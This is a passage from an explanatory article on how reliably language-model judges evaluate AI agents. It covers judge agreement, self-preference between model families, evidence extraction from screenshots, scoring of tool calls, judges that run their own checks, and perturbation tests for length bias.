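Any two of these judges agreed on 67.5 to 84.2% of the pairs of outputs, with published kappas of 0.58 to 0.79. The kappas look slightly too high, because they imply that judges would agree by chance on only about 23 to 25% of pairs. Two judges that choose between two outputs and a tie would agree by chance on at least a third of pairs if both chose each option about as often as the other judge did. Park and colleagues may have counted each of the four agents as a separate label. If 16% of the verdicts were ties and the rest were split evenly, chance agreement would be about 38% and the kappas would be 0.48 to 0.75.

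### Do judges favor agents from their own family?

All four judges in the table rated both GPT agents above both Claude agents. The gap averaged 158 Elo points under the Claude judges and 210 under the GPT judges, which correspond to win rates of 71% and 77% for the GPT agents. Each family of judges rated its own agents somewhat more favorably than the other family did.

Self-preference matters more when two agents are close. *AgentLens* had GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 judge the same trajectories from agents running those two models. The judges picked different winners in 36 of 157 comparisons (23%). In 29 of these (18% of all comparisons), each judge favored the agent from its own family, and in the other 7 (about 5%), each favored the other family's agent.

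Without self-preference, the two kinds of disagreement should be about equally common. If the comparisons were independent, a split at least as uneven as 29 to 7 would occur by chance only about 3 times in 10,000. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests because each pair of trajectories was compared on five dimensions, so the comparisons are not independent. Pleasantness, the most subjective dimension and the one where a judge's style bias can have the most influence, accounted for 11 of the 29 cases and none of the 7.

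The test measures only the two preferences combined. If GPT-5.5 adds g points to the GPT agent and Sonnet 4.6 adds c points to the Claude agent, the two judges' scores differ by g + c, so one of the judges could be unbiased. Both judges still preferred the GPT-5.5 agent on average, and changing the judge moved the average score by only about 4% of the full range.

A developer comparing agents from two families could use one judge from each and check by hand the comparisons where the judges disagree, which were 23% of the total in this test. A single judge from a third family would cost less, but it might have its own biases.

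### What the notes leave out

The evaluation in *EVIDENT* is close to an evidence lock, because its last step cannot see the original screenshots. It covers 220 tasks on English and Korean websites and assesses one run at a time:

1. The judge turns each screenshot into a text record of its wording and visual details.
2. It splits the agent's answer into claims. It then links each claim, and each item on a list of required evidence that people wrote, to entries in the record.
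3. It decides whether the linked entries support the claims and meet the requirements.

In one run, an agent recommended a piece of furniture on the site Chairish and mentioned its round top and slim legs. The product photograph showed both, so a human annotator accepted the answer as fully supported. But the record from the first step left out these details, and the later steps could not recover them. None of the three judge models identified the answer as supported.

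Extraction still helped far more often than it hurt. Nam and colleagues compared four kinds of input for the same judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, using human labels on 126 runs. The table shows the judge's agreement with those labels by run length.

| What the judge read | 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| All screenshots, at lower resolution | 72% | 64% | 68% |
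| Eight screenshots at a time, plus earlier extracted text | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Eight screenshots at a time | 63% | 58% | 58% |

Singh found the opposite with short answers, where locking the evidence lowered agreement by 4 to 6 points. This is probably because Singh's standard judge could read both answers in full, whereas a judge given 50 screenshots has to shrink them or read them in batches. Both methods lose information, and written notes seem to lose less.

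Nam and colleagues did not test a judge that reads the notes and can also open any screenshot at full size. Such a judge might have kept the benefit of extraction and still found the round table top. Access to the screenshots would probably help most on tasks that depend on images, where the extraction method agreed with people on 86% of runs, compared with 93 to 95% on other tasks. They also did not test comparisons between two runs, where notes would be more useful because there would be twice as many screenshots.

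### Judging tool calls

Tool calls are easier to check than recommendations, because a program can compare them with a correct sequence. Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, used this to test six judges. They created 3,808 business requests with known solutions, wrote each one at three levels of difficulty, and had five models propose tool calls. A program and the judges scored each proposal from 0 to 1 on four criteria: the choice of tools, the structure of the arguments, the order of the calls, and whether the calls covered the whole request. The measure of a judge is how close its scores come to the program's:

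Alignment = 1 − |program's score − judge's score|

An alignment of 80% therefore means that the judge was off by 0.2 on average, not that 80% of its verdicts were right. The table shows the range across the six judges on the hard requests, with and without the correct sequence in the prompt.

| Model that proposed the calls | With the correct sequence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 73.4–77.8% | 69.0–73.3% |
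| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.7–84.1% | 75.9–79.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.1–84.7% | 81.1–81.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.2–87.5% | 83.3–84.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.6–81.4% | 78.4–81.2% |

Without the correct sequence, the choice of judge changed alignment by at most about 4 points, while the choice of model being judged changed it by up to 15. Verma and colleagues interpret this as a limit that more capable judges cannot overcome. Another possible explanation is that the judges approved most proposals, since the prompt told them to start from full marks when they had no correct sequence. If a judge gives every proposal a 1, its alignment equals the program's average score, so lenient judges would all have similar alignment, and it would be higher on stronger models. Starting from 0.5 instead raised average alignment by 4.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.6 for SmolLM3-3B, but by 1 point or less for the other three.

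Showing the correct sequence did not always help, and on average it lowered alignment by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 points for GPT-5.4. The researchers suggest that these judges marked down valid calls made in a different order. As a check, they gave Gemini the correct sequence for a different request. Its alignment on hard requests was 78.9% with either the right sequence or the mismatched one, and 84.6% with none.

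Verma and colleagues take this as proof that Gemini follows the reference too closely, but if it did, it should have done much worse with an unrelated reference. Its alignment may have dropped because the prompt contained a reference at all, whether or not it was the right one. The paper also gives a second figure for Gemini with the right sequence, 82.2%, for what appears to be the same test, so the check needs repeating.

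Two methods that sometimes help judges evaluate short answers did little here. Turning on a judge's built-in reasoning changed its alignment by at most 0.3 points. Combining all six judges only matched the best single judge, which suggests that the judges shared most of their errors.

For one pair of judge and model, a detailed scoring format added 4.8 to 6.5 points over a free-form prompt. For another pair, it added 3.9 points on easy requests but lowered the result by 0.8 points on hard ones.

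These results cover proposed calls that no system ran, so they cannot show how a judge handles an error message or a tool that returns the wrong data.

### Judges that run their own checks

A judge that only reads what it receives cannot learn whether a file exists or a test still passes. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, describe such a judge as a function of the output x and the supplied context C:

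Verdict = J(x, C)

An "agent as a judge" can instead gather evidence before it decides. At each step t, it holds a state s, which contains everything it has read and found so far:

Action: a_t ~ π(· | s_t)

Observation: o_t = Ω(a_t)

New state: s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)

Verdict = g(s_T)

The policy π chooses the next check, Ω returns its result, and u adds the result to the state. After T steps, g turns the final state into a verdict. For the date bug, the starting state would hold both agents' fixes and reports. The judge might run the test suite on Agent B's code, see one failure, and rerun that test alone to see whether it concerns the empty date field. It could then do the same for Agent A.

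Under this definition, at least one of the judge's actions must obtain evidence, verify a specific point, or reassess a judgment in light of another check. A fixed test script can qualify if its result informs the verdict. Repeating an overall score is not enough, so five models that each vote once do not qualify.

You et al. compared five such judges on three benchmarks and describe the gains from this approach as uneven. Those benchmarks mostly test whether a judge prefers the same answer as people, which may not require outside evidence. The researchers therefore call for benchmarks that test how reliably judges seek evidence.

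The evaluator in *CodeHOI* gives some idea of what checks can achieve. A program first checks whether a simulation obeys physical laws, for example whether a hand passes through an object. A model then reviews the images, and the program's warnings limit the scores the model can give. Depending on the agent, 81 to 91% of the results this evaluator accepted met the benchmark's hidden criteria, compared with 51 to 74% of all final results.

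Some of that success arises because the evaluator and the hidden criteria use the same physical checks. Of the results the evaluator rejected, 16 to 50% met those criteria. Park and colleagues did not test a judge that saw only the images, so the benefit of the measurements is unknown.

A judge with tools can still ignore what it finds, as Brown and colleagues showed with their false expert notes. A developer should save the test results separately so that a verdict that conflicts with them is easy to spot. The developer should also keep a clean copy of each agent's files, because a judge that runs commands could change the evidence for the next check.

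### Which findings carry over to agents?

The table lists what these studies measured on agents' work. "Not measured" refers only to these studies, and other researchers may have run the missing tests.

| Finding on short answers | Result on agents' work | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts change with the order | 12–20% of pairs of finished results (Park and colleagues), small average effect on trajectories (*AgentLens*) | How often single verdicts on trajectories change |
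| Extracting evidence first can lower agreement with people | It raised agreement on single web runs (Nam and colleagues) | The effect on pairs of runs |
| Reasoning before scoring can help | Almost no effect on proposed tool calls (Verma and colleagues) | The effect on completed runs |
| Panels can beat a single judge | Six judges only matched the best one on proposed tool calls (Verma and colleagues) | The effect on completed runs |
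| Some judges favor longer outputs | Not measured | Whether extra steps or a longer report win verdicts |
| Judges favor formatting and some tones | Not measured separately | Whether access to logs reduces the effect |
| Stated confidence can be unreliable | Not measured | Whether confidence identifies wrong verdicts on trajectories |

The most serious gap for the date bug is the missing test of length, and *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) provides a way to fill it. The method damages a copy of a correct trajectory, so the right verdict is known without human labels. One of its nine changes adds redundant steps, which can be used to test how judges treat padding in whole runs. Other changes alter an argument in a tool call, remove a required argument, insert a call to a tool that does not exist, or stop the run halfway.

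KC has published results only for text answers, from a single small judge, Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen chose answers padded with repeated sentences in 3 of 40 English comparisons (7.5%) and 10 of 40 Hindi ones (25%). Swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 37% of English pairs and 52% of Swahili pairs. These results are weak evidence of how a leading model would judge a whole agent run.

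The changes also need checking before anyone relies on them. Removing an intermediate step may make a run more efficient instead of worse. When a tool's result is altered, the agent may have responded reasonably to the altered result. The padding repeats existing steps, so it may be as easy to spot as the repeated lists that GPT-4 usually caught in 2023. A harder test would add steps that look productive, such as extra searches and a second summary, while leaving the final code unchanged.
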